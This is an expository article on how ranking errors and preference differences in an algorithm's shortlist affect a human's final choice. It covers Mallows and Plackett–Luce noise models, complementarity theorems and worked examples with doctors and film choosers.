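# How ranking errors in an algorithm's shortlist change what a person chooses

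## From a ranked list to a human choice: the basic set-up

A shortlisting algorithm ranks many options and shows a person the top few, and the person then picks one. Map applications do this with routes, streaming services with films, and some diagnostic programs with diseases. The algorithm makes mistakes, as people do, and it may also rank by a standard that the person does not share. Researchers in computer science, statistics and psychology have asked how these problems change the final pick, and whether the person ends up better or worse off than without the algorithm.

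*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice chooses one of three routes. Her true preference order is A, B, C, and only A has any value to her. She cannot always tell A from B. Nine times in ten she ranks the routes A, B, C and takes A, and one time in ten she ranks them B, A, C and takes B. If a map application shows her only A and C, she takes A every time, because both of her rankings put A above C.

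How often Alice chooses correctly depends on which two routes the application shows. If it showed A and B, she would be right 90% of the time, the same as without help. She would never take A if it showed only B and C. The example is also generous, because Alice makes only one kind of mistake and the application makes none.

In the general version, described by Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, the algorithm ranks all n options and shows the top k as a shortlist. The chooser (the person who makes the final pick) has a ranking of the same n options and takes whichever of the k stands highest in it. The chooser cannot pick any of the other n − k options. Donahue and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to people who could not look at everything anyway, such as a reader faced with a day's news. The assumption fits less well for a shopper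 who can scroll to the next page.

If the chooser treats the shortlist as an unordered set, only a ranking error that moves an option across the cut can change the choice. If the algorithm swaps two options that are both above the cut, or both below it, the chooser still sees the same k options.

### Where errors come from and how they reach the choice

An agent's true ranking is the order it would give if it made no mistakes. Noise is the random error that makes its ranking on a given occasion differ from that order. Alice puts B above A on one trip in ten because of noise, so she will probably get the order right on the next trip.

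Misalignment is a difference between the algorithm's true ranking and the chooser's, and better data about the options will not remove it. Song and colleagues give the example of Alice, who likes horror films, and Bob, who likes comedies. If a film service uses a single ranking for both, that ranking must differ from at least one of theirs. The map application in the route example is also misaligned. Its ranking has no noise, but it places C above B, and Alice prefers B to C. The ranking is still top-aligned, because it puts her favourite first and differs from hers only further down. In this case the difference helps her, and Song and colleagues work out when misalignment can help.

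Noise and misalignment both affect the final choice through either exclusion or an order effect. Exclusion occurs when an option falls below the cut. If the application drops A, Alice cannot choose it, however good her judgement. An order effect occurs when an option's place in the list changes how likely the person is to choose it. Suppose the application shows Alice the same two routes, A and C, on two mornings, but puts C at the top on the second. In a hurry, she taps the top route.

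Song and colleagues leave order effects out of their model, though they say that people are almost certainly not so indifferent to order in practice. Donahue and colleagues model both an "unanchored" chooser, whose ranking is independent of the algorithm's, and an "anchored" one, whose ranking shifts towards the displayed order. The distinction matters in practice because a longer shortlist makes exclusion rarer but does not by itself reduce an order effect.

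### Three baselines

Whether a shortlist helped depends on which performances are compared, out of the person alone, the algorithm alone, and both together. In the model of Donahue and colleagues, the algorithm shortlists k of n items, and the value of k determines which of the three applies. When k = n, the person sees every item and decides alone. When k = 1, the algorithm has in effect decided, and for any value in between, the two decide together.

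Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone, which a shortlist can achieve even when the two are equally accurate. Song and colleagues instead test for uplift, which requires every type of person to do better with the algorithm than without it. They leave out the comparison with the algorithm alone because, when people want different things, there is no objective ranking to score it against, and its solo performance depends on whose preferences are used.

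Whether working with an AI appears to improve performance can depend on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects also had a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments covered many kinds of joint work and their results varied widely, so neither average is a prediction for shortlists. Most experiments in this literature measure only the person alone and the pair, so they cannot detect complementarity, where the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

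### The pick that nobody observes

The person-alone baseline is harder to establish. The shortlist's effect on Alice on a particular morning is the difference between the route she takes with it and the route she would have taken without it. We cannot observe both, a limitation that Holland (1986) named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Asking Alice afterwards what she would have done does not solve this, because she has already seen the list and it may influence her answer.

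In a mathematical model, a theorist can avoid the problem by assuming a probability distribution over rankings. The theorist draws one ranking for Alice from it, then finds her top option among all n and her top option among the k on the shortlist. The individual effect is then known exactly, but it is only as believable as the assumed distribution.

Randomised experiments replace the individual effect with an average. Experimenters show the algorithm's output to some people, or on some cases, at random, and compare the groups. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk-assessment recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was on view, yet the rate of wrong decisions did not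 change. The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead derived limits on how well it could have done, and found that it tended to do worse than the judge. (A single recommendation is not a shortlist, but the three comparisons are the same.)

An average can hide how many people a shortlist helps and how many it misleads. Suppose 70 of 100 people find the best option unaided, and 75 of a similar 100 find it with a shortlist. The shortlist may have helped five people and misled nobody, or helped 30 and misled 25, because both would produce the same results.

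Some experiments compare each person's decisions with and without an algorithm's advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a 2026 experiment, clinicians received an AI system's advice on all but one randomly selected case, which they decided without it. But a clinician who has already seen the advice on other patients may no longer decide as a newcomer would. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define the skilling effect as the difference in outcomes between unaided decisions by people who have previously used the algorithm and unaided decisions by people who never have. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

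The remaining substitute is to use preferences recorded beforehand, which relies on what Holland called the scientific solution of measuring a person earlier and assuming that the earlier value still holds. Song and colleagues took about 5,000 rankings of sushi from an existing survey, treated each as somebody's true ranking of five kinds, added artificial noise, and simulated menus of three. Nobody in the survey chose from such a menu. The data also cannot separate real differences in taste from reporting errors, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so the division between misalignment and noise is an assumption.

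With a further assumption, researchers can learn more than an average from unaided answers. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, consider people who must choose from an algorithm's set. They define harm as a case where someone who was right alone would have been wrong with the set. Without extra assumptions, no data can show how often this happens, because it depends on what the same person would pick both with and without the set. They therefore assume that anyone who finds the right option in a larger set would also find it in a smaller set that still contains it. Harm then occurs only when the set leaves out the right answer, so a researcher with unaided answers can count the cases where this happened and the person was right alone.

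This assumption always holds for a chooser with a fixed ranking, like the one in the models above. It could fail if the order of the options affects the choice, for instance if the shorter list put the right option at the bottom. No experiment can test the assumption directly. Experiments can test a weaker version about success rates across people, which gives upper and lower limits on harm instead of a single figure.

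### Two models of a noisy ranking

The theory also needs a rule for how likely each mistaken ranking is. The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, counts inversions, that is, pairs of options that a ranking places in the opposite order to the true ranking. Each added inversion makes a ranking less likely by the same factor:

P(ranking) = exp(−φ × number of inversions) / Z

Here φ is the accuracy parameter, and Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all possible rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to one. At φ = 0 every order would be equally likely, and as φ grows the true order takes up more and more of the probability. For three options whose true order is A, B, C, and with φ = 1, each inversion divides the probability by about 2.72:

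| Ranking | Inversions | Probability | Shortlist at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.486 | A and B |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.179 | A and C |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.179 | A and B |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.066 | B and C |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.066 | A and C |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.024 | B and C |

The best option comes first in the top two rows, so an agent with this accuracy ranks it first 66.5% of the time. It comes last in two rows, with a combined probability of 9%, so an algorithm with this accuracy that shows two options excludes the best one that often.

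The same φ means different things for lists of different lengths, as Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) warn experimenters in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*. (Their parameter equals exp(−φ) in the notation used here, so lower values mean higher accuracy.) At φ = 1, a ranking of three options puts 23% of its pairs in the wrong order on average, while a ranking of ten gets only about 10% wrong. The chance that the best option comes first falls only slightly, from 66.5% to 63.2%, although the chance of picking it at random falls from 33% to 10%.

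Lengthening a Mallows list amounts to adding options at the bottom of the true order, whereas a real catalogue also gains good options as it grows. Boehmer and colleagues found that their real-world rankings behaved like a rescaled version of the Mallows model rather than the standard one. Results for three options at a fixed φ are therefore a poor guide to a catalogue of thousands.

Random utility models start from values. Each option has a true value, the agent perceives that value with a random error, and the agent sorts the options by what it perceives. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve, the result is the Plackett–Luce model. It fills the ranking from the top, one place at a time. For three options,

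P(A, B, C) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

where a = exp(value of A / β), and likewise for b and c. The first fraction is the chance that A takes first place, and the second is the chance that B beats C to the next. A larger β means more noise.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies firms that hire from noisy rankings and places the Mallows and random utility models in one family. In every model in this family, a more accurate ranking gives a first choice that is at least as good on average, even after some options are removed from the finished ranking. A shortlist removes options in the same way, so for any given shortlist, a more accurate chooser can expect to do at least as well as a less accurate one.

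The chance of a ranking error depends on the gaps in value between options in the Plackett–Luce model, but only on their order in the Mallows model. If A, B and C have values 3, 2 and 1, and β = 1, the Plackett–Luce model puts A first 66.5% of the time, the same figure as in the table. If B's value rises to 2.9, A comes first only 49% of the time, because A and B are now hard to tell apart. The Mallows figure stays at 66.5%. Under Plackett–Luce, the most common mistakes are therefore between options of nearly equal value, so the chooser loses little from them, whereas under Mallows an agent confuses neighbours in the ranking just as often when the gap between them is large.

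## Theory with a shared goal: when a noisy shortlist improves the pick

Suppose a doctor has to choose between three diagnoses, A, B and C, and A is correct. On her own, she picks A about two-thirds of the time. An algorithm also meant to identify the correct diagnosis ranks the same three, puts A first equally often, and shows her its top two. Donahue and colleagues proved in a 2024 AAAI paper that this shortlist makes her more likely to choose correctly, even though the algorithm is no more accurate than she is, as long as her errors are independent of the algorithm's.

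Independence is plausible when the person and the algorithm rely on different evidence. In Donahue and colleagues' example, the doctor has talked to the patient, while the algorithm has learned from a very large set of records. The gain is modest, though, and the shortlist also causes many new mistakes.

### Three options, two shown

Let both rankings follow the Mallows model with true order A, B, C and accuracy φ = 1. Adding up rows of the table at the end of the previous section, the algorithm shows A and B 66.5% of the time, A and C 24.5% of the time, and B and C 9.0% of the time. The doctor's own ranking puts A above B with probability 73.1% and A above C with probability 84.4%. She can pick A only from the first two shortlists, so her chance of success is

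0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 0.693

Alone, she succeeds 66.5% of the time. Comparing her first choice among all three diagnoses with her first choice on the shortlist, for each ranking she might have, shows how the shortlist changes individual picks. The table gives the results as percentages of all cases.

| Unaided pick | Picks A from the shortlist | Picks B | Picks C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
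| A | 60.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 66.5 |
| B | 4.4 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 24.5 |
| C | 4.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | 69.3 | 24.5 | 6.2 | 100 |

The shortlist changes her pick only when the algorithm drops her first choice, which happens in 18.0% of cases. In 8.8% of all cases she switches from a wrong diagnosis to A, in 6.0% she switches from A to a wrong diagnosis, and in 3.2% she switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. Slightly fewer than half of the changes are improvements, but they outnumber the harmful changes by about three to two, so she picks A 2.8 percentage points more often with the shortlist.

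B's share of the picks is the same with the shortlist as without it, so A's entire gain comes from C's share. The doctor picks C only if the algorithm keeps it on the shortlist and the doctor then ranks it above the other option. Because the algorithm's errors are independent of the doctor's, both seldom happen together.

### Good events and bad events

To prove the result in general, Donahue and colleagues compare the pair with the algorithm alone. They consider every combination of the algorithm's ranking and the chooser's ranking. A combination is a "good event" if the pair picks the best option although the algorithm didn't rank it first, and a "bad event" if the algorithm ranked it first but the chooser picks something else from the shortlist. The pair does better than the algorithm if good events have more total probability than bad ones. If the algorithm and the chooser are equally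 accurate, the pair then also does better than the chooser alone.

Each good event has exactly one bad event as its partner. Swapping the best option with the one the algorithm wrongly put first, in both rankings, turns the good event into its partner. In one example from the paper, the best option is A, the algorithm's order is C, A, B, and the doctor's is B, A, C. The shortlist is C and A, and she correctly picks A. Swapping A and C turns the algorithm's order into A, C, B and the doctor's into B, C, A. Now the algorithm ranks A first, but she picks C. The same swap turns any bad event back into a good one, so every bad event also has exactly one good partner.

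This holds for any number of options, any shortlist shorter than the full list, and any probability model. There are therefore always as many good events as bad ones, and if all rankings were equally likely, the shortlist would bring no gain. Any gain has to come from good events that are more probable than the bad events they are paired with.

With three options and two shown, there are 36 combinations of rankings, of which six are good events and six are bad. At φ = 1 their probabilities are as follows.

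| Good event (algorithm / doctor) | Probability | Its bad partner (algorithm / doctor) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAC / ABC | 8.70% | ABC / BAC | 8.70% |
| BAC / ACB | 3.20% | ABC / BCA | 3.20% |
| BAC / CAB | 1.18% | ABC / CBA | 1.18% |
| CAB / ABC | 3.20% | ACB / CBA | 0.43% |
| CAB / ACB | 1.18% | ACB / CAB | 1.18% |
| CAB / BAC | 1.18% | ACB / BCA | 1.18% |
| Total | 18.64% | Total | 15.87% |

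Five of the six pairs cancel exactly. The entire gain of 2.77 points comes from the fourth row, where the algorithm puts the worst diagnosis first and the best one second, while the doctor ranks all three correctly. The corresponding bad event happens only if the doctor gets the order completely backwards, which is rare.

### The proof for longer lists

Theorem 1 of the paper covers any number of options above two, provided the algorithm shows exactly two and both parties have the same φ. The proof counts inversions, because in a Mallows model the probability of a pair of rankings depends only on their total number of inversions.

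In any good event, let X be the option that the algorithm ranked first. The shortlist has only two options, so the best option must be second in the algorithm's ranking. Swapping these adjacent options removes exactly one inversion from that ranking, which by itself makes the bad event exp(φ) times as likely as the good one.

The chooser picked the best option, so her ranking must place it above X, say by d places. Swapping the two moves the best option down d places, which adds d inversions because it passes a worse option at each step. X then moves up the remaining d − 1 places, which removes at most d − 1 inversions, so the swap adds at least one overall. This offsets the inversion removed from the algorithm's ranking, so no bad event is more likely than its good partner.

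The last step is to find one pair in which the good event is strictly more likely. Donahue and colleagues use the case where the algorithm ranks the worst option first and the best second, while the chooser ranks the best first and the worst last. With n options, swapping these two options adds 2n − 3 inversions to the chooser's ranking and removes one from the algorithm's. For n = 3, the net change is two, which makes the good event exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the bad one. This case is the fourth row of the table.

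The argument depends on the algorithm showing only two options (k = 2). If it shows three, the best option may be third on its list, and the swap can remove as many as three inversions from the algorithm's ranking while adding only one to the chooser's. Some bad events are then more likely than their partners, so the proof has to compare total probabilities instead of comparing events pair by pair.

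Later papers confirmed this conclusion. Song and colleagues proved that a chooser who is as accurate as the algorithm gains from any shortlist that has more than one option but leaves at least one out. The result also holds if she values options other than the best, as long as the algorithm's true ranking matches hers on every option she values. *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, by Shahkar, Song and colleagues, gives a proof for both the Mallows and the Plackett–Luce models that splits success into two steps, in which the algorithm includes the best option and the chooser then picks it.

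In the three-diagnosis case, the algorithm's shortlist includes A 91.0% of the time. If the other diagnosis on those shortlists were always B, the doctor would pick A from them 73.1% of the time, and her overall success rate would be 66.5% (91.0% × 73.1%), exactly what she achieves alone. But in about a quarter of those shortlists the other diagnosis is C, which she finds easier to reject. This raises the rate at which she picks A from them to 76.1% and her overall success rate to 69.3%.

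A shortlist can help more when there are more options. With four options at φ = 1, either party alone finds the best one 64.4% of the time. A shortlist of two raises this to 68.3%, but a shortlist of three raises it only to 66.4%, because dropping a single option rarely changes the result. With ten options, a shortlist of two raises the success rate from 63.2% to 67.9%.

### When one party is more accurate

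Equal accuracy is a special case, so it doesn't show whether software can help a doctor who is more accurate than it is. For n = 3 and k = 2, Donahue and colleagues derived exact formulas for any two values of φ. The table applies them to two accuracy levels.

| Doctor's φ | Algorithm's φ | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 66.5% | 50.6% | 63.0% |
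| 0.5 | 1 | 50.6% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 53.0% |

The middle two rows use the same two accuracies with the roles swapped. The pair succeeds 63.0% of the time when the doctor is more accurate and 58.5% when the algorithm is. According to the paper's Lemma 4, the better party should always have the human's role, but the printed inequality is reversed and gives the advantage to pairs in which the algorithm's φ is higher. The first version, from 2023, has the same error. The surrounding text and the appendix have the correct direction, and the algebra confirms it. If a = exp(−φ) for the algorithm and h = exp(−φ) for the human, the pair's success rate minus its rate with the roles swapped has the same sign as (a − h)(1 + ah), which is positive exactly when the human is more accurate.

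The human's accuracy matters more because the algorithm has the easier job. It only has to get A into the top two, which it does 91.0% of the time at φ = 1 and 81.4% at φ = 0.5. The doctor has to rank A above whatever else is on the list. In the middle two rows, when A is on the list, she does this 77.4% of the time if she is the accurate one and 64.3% if she is not. Reduced accuracy therefore lowers the doctor's success rate at her step by 13 points, compared with under 10 points for the algorithm at its step.

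The difference is larger when either the doctor or the algorithm is perfect. A perfect doctor using an algorithm at φ = 1 is right 91.0% of the time, since she fails only when A is missing from the shortlist. Accuracy drops to 73.1% if the algorithm is perfect and the doctor is at φ = 1, because the shortlist always shows A with B, the diagnosis she is most likely to confuse with it.

Two further lemmas concern how much the partners' accuracy, φ, can differ before complementarity disappears. According to Lemma 2, a more accurate human still gains from a less accurate algorithm if the algorithm's φ is at least the human's φ divided by 1.3 and no more than 0.3 below it. When the algorithm is more accurate, Lemma 3 guarantees complementarity only for a much smaller gap: the algorithm's φ can exceed the human's by up to 1% if the human's is at most 1. If the algorithm's φ is at least 1 and exceeds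 the human's by 0.15 or more, complementarity is impossible.

These bounds are cautious, and solving the underlying inequalities gives the exact range. For a doctor with φ = 1, complementarity occurs when the algorithm's φ is between about 0.74 and 1.14. This means that if the doctor working alone is right 66.5% of the time, complementarity requires an algorithm that, working alone, is right between 58.7% and 70.4% of the time.

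The shortlist harms the doctor below the lower end of this range, as in the second row of the table, where she does 3.6 points worse with it. Above the upper end, she still benefits from the shortlist and keeps improving as the algorithm does. Complementarity fails there only because the algorithm alone would do better than the pair. In the third row, the shortlist takes a weak doctor from 50.6% to 58.5%, but she would reach 66.5% by always accepting the algorithm's first choice. Whether that result counts as a success depends on whether the algorithm would be allowed to decide alone.

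### Checks with random utility models

Donahue and colleagues also ran simulations with a random utility model to see whether the result depends on the Mallows model. In the first version of the paper, they used five options, one with a true value of 0.5 and four with a true value of 0.1. Both parties perceived each value with a normally distributed error of variance 0.05. For each shortlist length, they ran ten trials of 50,000 simulated choices. The pair beat either party alone at every length from two to four.

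A second simulation used ten options and a shortlist of two, and varied the human's and the algorithm's noise levels separately. Wherever the two levels were equal, the human and algorithm together did better than either alone. As in the Mallows model, this advantage extended further into settings where the human was more accurate than into settings where the algorithm was. These results were simulated for particular settings and not proved, though Shahkar and colleagues later proved the equal-accuracy case for errors that follow the Gumbel distribution.

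The size of the gain depends on the model, even when each party alone is right equally often. In the Plackett–Luce example from the previous section, with values of 3, 2 and 1, either party alone is again right 66.5% of the time. With two options shown, the pair is right 72.9% of the time, a gain of 6.3 points compared with 2.8 under the Mallows model. The gain is larger mainly because the algorithm excludes A, the best option, less often. A Plackett–Luce ranking puts A last 5.3% of the time, against 9.0% for a Mallows ranking. If B's value rises to 2.9, the gain shrinks to 2.6 points (from 49.0% to 51.6%), because most shortlists then consist of two options that the doctor can barely tell apart.

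### Independent errors

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the doctor's and the algorithm's errors are independent. If the algorithm's ranking were always identical to the doctor's, her first choice would always be on the shortlist and her pick would never change. If the algorithm duplicated her ranking half the time and were independent otherwise, the gain in the three-diagnosis case would fall by half, to 1.4 points. Donahue and colleagues note that a person and an algorithm may draw on correlated sources of information, in which case they will tend to err on the same cases.

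Complementarity is not guaranteed in general. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies yes-or-no classification by agents whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It shows that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities into one answer will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate agent, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same agent. A shortlist is a different procedure, but a proof of complementarity still needs an assumption about how the errors are related, and someone has to check that assumption in each application.

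*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and found that human and model errors were far from independent. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.963. On 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict the size of an effect, it was 0.216. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench is probably unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

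Byun and Wilder also asked when a person can be sure an AI's forecast will help without knowing exactly how good it is. If the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, and the AI's forecast tracks the truth to at least some known degree, a cautious way of combining the forecasts always helps. If the errors are positively correlated, a gain is guaranteed only if the AI is informative enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the shared error. Adding the model's ordinary forecast this way did not improve on the best use of the human forecast alone on ForecastBench, but it cut the squared error by about 3% on the survey experiments.

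They then tried to make the model's errors more useful by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to look for factors that people miss. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task produced a negative correlation. This was an instruction to argue against the expected answer, applied to the survey experiments, and it reduced the squared error by about 6%.

These forecasts are single numbers, and a correlation between them does not convert into a Mallows parameter. They also come from language models, while a route planner or a diagnostic program may make errors less like a person's. Still, the range from 0.216 to 0.963 suggests that independence varies widely between tasks, and that when errors overlap, the gains computed above are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

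A person may also be unaware of the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who combines her own evidence with an AI's as if the two were independent, when they are partly the same. This mistake, known as correlation neglect, means she in effect counts the shared evidence twice. The benefit of the AI is then the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it, and the penalty can be large enough to leave her worse off than if she had decided alone. The doctor in the shortlist model cannot make this mistake, because she learns nothing from the list beyond which options are on it.

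### Shared and separate blind spots

So far, both parties have been right on average, with the best option first in their true rankings. Shahkar and colleagues let an agent's rankings scatter around a mistaken order. When both parties have the same mistaken order and the shortlist shows two of at least four options, the pair still does better than either party alone if the best option is second in that order. The shortlist brings no gain if the best option is in one of the bottom two places.

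The three-diagnosis table contains an example of the harm. Suppose C is the correct diagnosis, but the doctor and the algorithm both tend to rank it last, perhaps because the disease doesn't match its textbook description. The doctor would pick C 9.0% of the time alone, but only 6.2% of the time with the shortlist. The shortlist makes her less likely to pick a good option that she and the algorithm both underrate, just as it makes her less likely to pick a bad one.

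The opposite happens when the two parties overrate different options. Suppose that A is correct, the algorithm's rankings centre on C, A, B, and the doctor's centre on B, A, C, with φ = 1 for both. Each alone finds A only 24.5% of the time. Together they find it 51.1% of the time, because the algorithm usually removes B, which the doctor overrates, and she usually rejects C, which the algorithm overrates. If both had overrated B, the shortlist would have left the figure at 24.5%. Two pairs whose members are all equally inaccurate can therefore get very different results, and measuring each party's accuracy separately would not show which pair would do better. Shahkar and colleagues proved that a pair always achieves complementarity when the two parties are equally noisy and overrate the same number of options, with none in common. For the Mallows model, the proof also requires some mild further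 conditions.

### An unordered list that the chooser can judge

The results also assume that the displayed order doesn't anchor the chooser. Donahue and colleagues show that if the doctor starts from that order, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone. The 69.3% figure therefore applies when the interface hides the order or the person ignores it.

The last assumption is that she can judge any options on the list, and that her accuracy does not depend on which options appear or how many. A doctor who has never seen a case of A may be unable to compare it with other diagnoses. In the extreme case, she picks at random from the two diagnoses shown and, with an algorithm at φ = 1, is right 45.5% of the time. This is better than guessing among all three (33.3%), but far below the 66.5% she would get by taking the algorithm's first choice.

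The figure for the person alone also assumes that she considers every option, but shortlists are often meant for people who cannot. Suppose the doctor has time to examine only two of the three diagnoses and, without the algorithm, examines two at random. Her success rate alone is then 52.5%, and the shortlist that added 2.8 points before now adds 16.8. The difference would be much greater for a catalogue of thousands, because hardly anyone can rank the whole catalogue. The theorem addresses the harder question of whether a shortlist can help someone who has time to consider every option, so it probably understates the benefit for most users of search engines and streaming services.

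## Theory with different preferences: which disagreements help and which harm

The doctor and the algorithm in the last section had the same true ranking, but a film service and its user often have different ones. Song and colleagues proved that only some of these disagreements make the shortlist less useful. Depending on where it occurs, a disagreement can make the chooser more likely to get her favourite than full agreement would, as in the route example.

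Suppose Alice is choosing among three films, and her true ranking is A, B, C. An algorithm shows her two of them. Her ranking and the algorithm's both follow the Mallows model with φ = 1. For now, only A has any value to her, a case known as top-item recovery. The algorithm's true ranking can be any of the six possible orders, and we name the algorithm after that order, so the ACB algorithm has the true ranking A, C, B. Donahue and colleagues studied the case of the ABC algorithm, whose true ranking is the same as Alice's.

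### What one swap does

Lemma 1 of the paper compares two equally noisy algorithms whose true rankings differ only in that options i and j are swapped. Alice prefers i to j. If the algorithm moves i down to j's place and j up to i's, Alice becomes less likely to pick i and more likely to pick every other option, including those the swap did not move. The probabilities stay the same only if she cannot tell i and j apart at all. As expected, j gains, since the algorithm now shows it more often.

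Swapping B and C in the algorithm's ranking changes Alice's picks as follows.

| Algorithm | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 69.3% | 24.5% | 6.2% |
| ACB | 74.0% | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The swap leaves A at the top of the algorithm's ranking, so A appears on the shortlist as often as before, but the film beside it changes. As in the diagnosis example, the ABC algorithm shows A with B 66.5% of the time and with C 24.5% of the time. The ACB algorithm reverses these figures. Alice ranks A above B with probability 73.1% and above C with probability 84.4%. For about 42% of her visits, the swap therefore replaces B with C, which she confuses with A less often. Multiplying 42% by the 11.3-point difference between her two probabilities gives the gain of 4.8 points.

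The general proof follows the same steps. With a shortlist of two, the swap does not change how often any third option r appears with an option other than i and j. Before the swap, the algorithm shows r with i more often than with j, and the swap exchanges these two probabilities. Since Alice prefers i to j, she chooses r over j more often than over i, so the swap makes her choose r more often. With a longer shortlist, the same comparison works for each possible set of further options shown with r. The proof assumes only that swapping a correctly ordered pair in a ranking makes that ranking less likely, and that the labels of the options do not matter. According to Song and colleagues, the Mallows and Plackett–Luce models both satisfy these assumptions.

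### The best and worst rankings

Theorem 1 follows from the lemma once the options have values. If i and j tie for the lowest value, the swap moves probability from a worthless option to options worth at least as much, so Alice gains. If i is her most valuable option, the swap moves probability from it to worse ones, so she loses. Neither conclusion depends on how the algorithm ranks the remaining options, so a designer can apply the theorem repeatedly, one swap at a time.

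This leads to Theorem 2, which identifies the best and worst rankings for top-item recovery. If a true ranking does not have A at the top, swapping A with the top option helps Alice. After that, swapping any two worthless options that are in Alice's order also helps her. These swaps end with A first and all the other options in the reverse of Alice's order. The opposite swaps lead to the worst ranking, with the other options in Alice's order and A last.

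Ten options make 45 pairs. The best ranking orders 36 of them differently from Alice and the worst only nine, but those nine all include her favourite. Someone who judged the two algorithms by how many pairs they ordered as Alice does would choose the wrong one. Song and colleagues extend the result to a chooser with several equally good favourites, for whom the best ranking puts all the favourites first and reverses the chooser's order of the other options.

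### All six rankings of three films

Alice finds A 66.5% of the time without help. The table shows her success rate with each possible algorithm, split into the chance that A is on the shortlist and the chance that she then picks it.

| Algorithm | A is on the shortlist | Alice picks A if it is there | Alice picks A overall | Change from choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACB | 91.0% | 81.4% | 74.0% | +7.5 points |
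| ABC | 91.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% | +2.8 |
| CAB | 75.5% | 83.1% | 62.7% | −3.8 |
| BAC | 75.5% | 74.5% | 56.2% | −10.3 |
| CBA | 33.5% | 81.4% | 27.2% | −39.3 |
| BCA | 33.5% | 76.1% | 25.5% | −41.0 |

How often A reaches the shortlist depends only on where the algorithm ranks it. For a given rank of A, Alice does 1.7 to 6.5 points better if the algorithm ranks C above B, because C is the weaker rival and makes A easier to recognise. Moving A down has a much larger effect. Alice does 11 to 13 points worse when A falls from first place to second, and another 31 to 36 points worse when it falls from second to third. This is because she can still pick A whichever rival appears with it, but cannot pick a film she never sees.

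The number of disagreements is again a poor guide to how good an algorithm is for Alice. The BAC algorithm ranks one pair differently from her and the CAB algorithm ranks two differently, yet CAB is better for her. CBA, which reverses every pair, is slightly better for her than BCA, which gets one pair right.

Theorem 1 cannot rank every pair of algorithms. Going from ABC to CAB requires swapping B with C, which helps Alice, and then A with C, which harms her. The theorem does not determine which effect is larger, because that depends on the algorithm's noise. In the table, ABC is ahead by 6.6 points, but if the algorithm's φ rises from 1 to 2, CAB is ahead, 74.3% to 73.3%. The two are equal when φ is about 1.87.

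Ranking Alice's favourite, A, second is risky only if the algorithm is noisy, because errors can then push A off the shortlist. Without noise, the algorithm would show A and C every time, whether its true ranking was ACB or CAB, and Alice would pick A 84.4% of the time in either case. Whether the algorithm shares her favourite therefore matters less than whether it keeps A on the shortlist.

### Options of middling value

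A second-best film is usually worth something. If B is worth more than C and less than A, demoting it makes Alice more likely to get A but also more likely to get C, and Theorem 1 no longer applies. For shortlists of two, Song and colleagues' proofs contain an exact expression for the result. When i and j swap places, Alice's expected value changes by the sum, over every other option r, of

ψ(i, j, r) × [ (v_r − v_i) × P(i beats r) − (v_r − v_j) × P(j beats r) ]

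Here v_r is the value of r to Alice, and P(i beats r) is the chance that she ranks i above r. The weight ψ(i, j, r) is the chance, before the swap, that the shortlist is {i, r} minus the chance, also before the swap, that it is {j, r}. This weight is never negative.

When r is the favourite, each product inside the brackets is the expected loss from showing a particular rival beside it. This is how much worse the rival is than r, multiplied by the chance that Alice picks it by mistake. The loss is small when the rival is almost as good as r, and it can be small even for a terrible rival if Alice rarely picks it.

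Suppose that, of the three films, A is worth 100 to Alice and C is worth 0. At φ = 1 she mistakenly prefers C to A 15.6% of the time, so C loses her 15.6 on average. She prefers B to A 26.9% of the time, so the average loss from B is 26.9 if B is worth 0 and 15.6 if it is worth 42. The ACB algorithm is therefore better for her than the ABC algorithm if B is worth less than 42, and worse if B is worth more. The threshold of 42 depends on how accurate Alice is.

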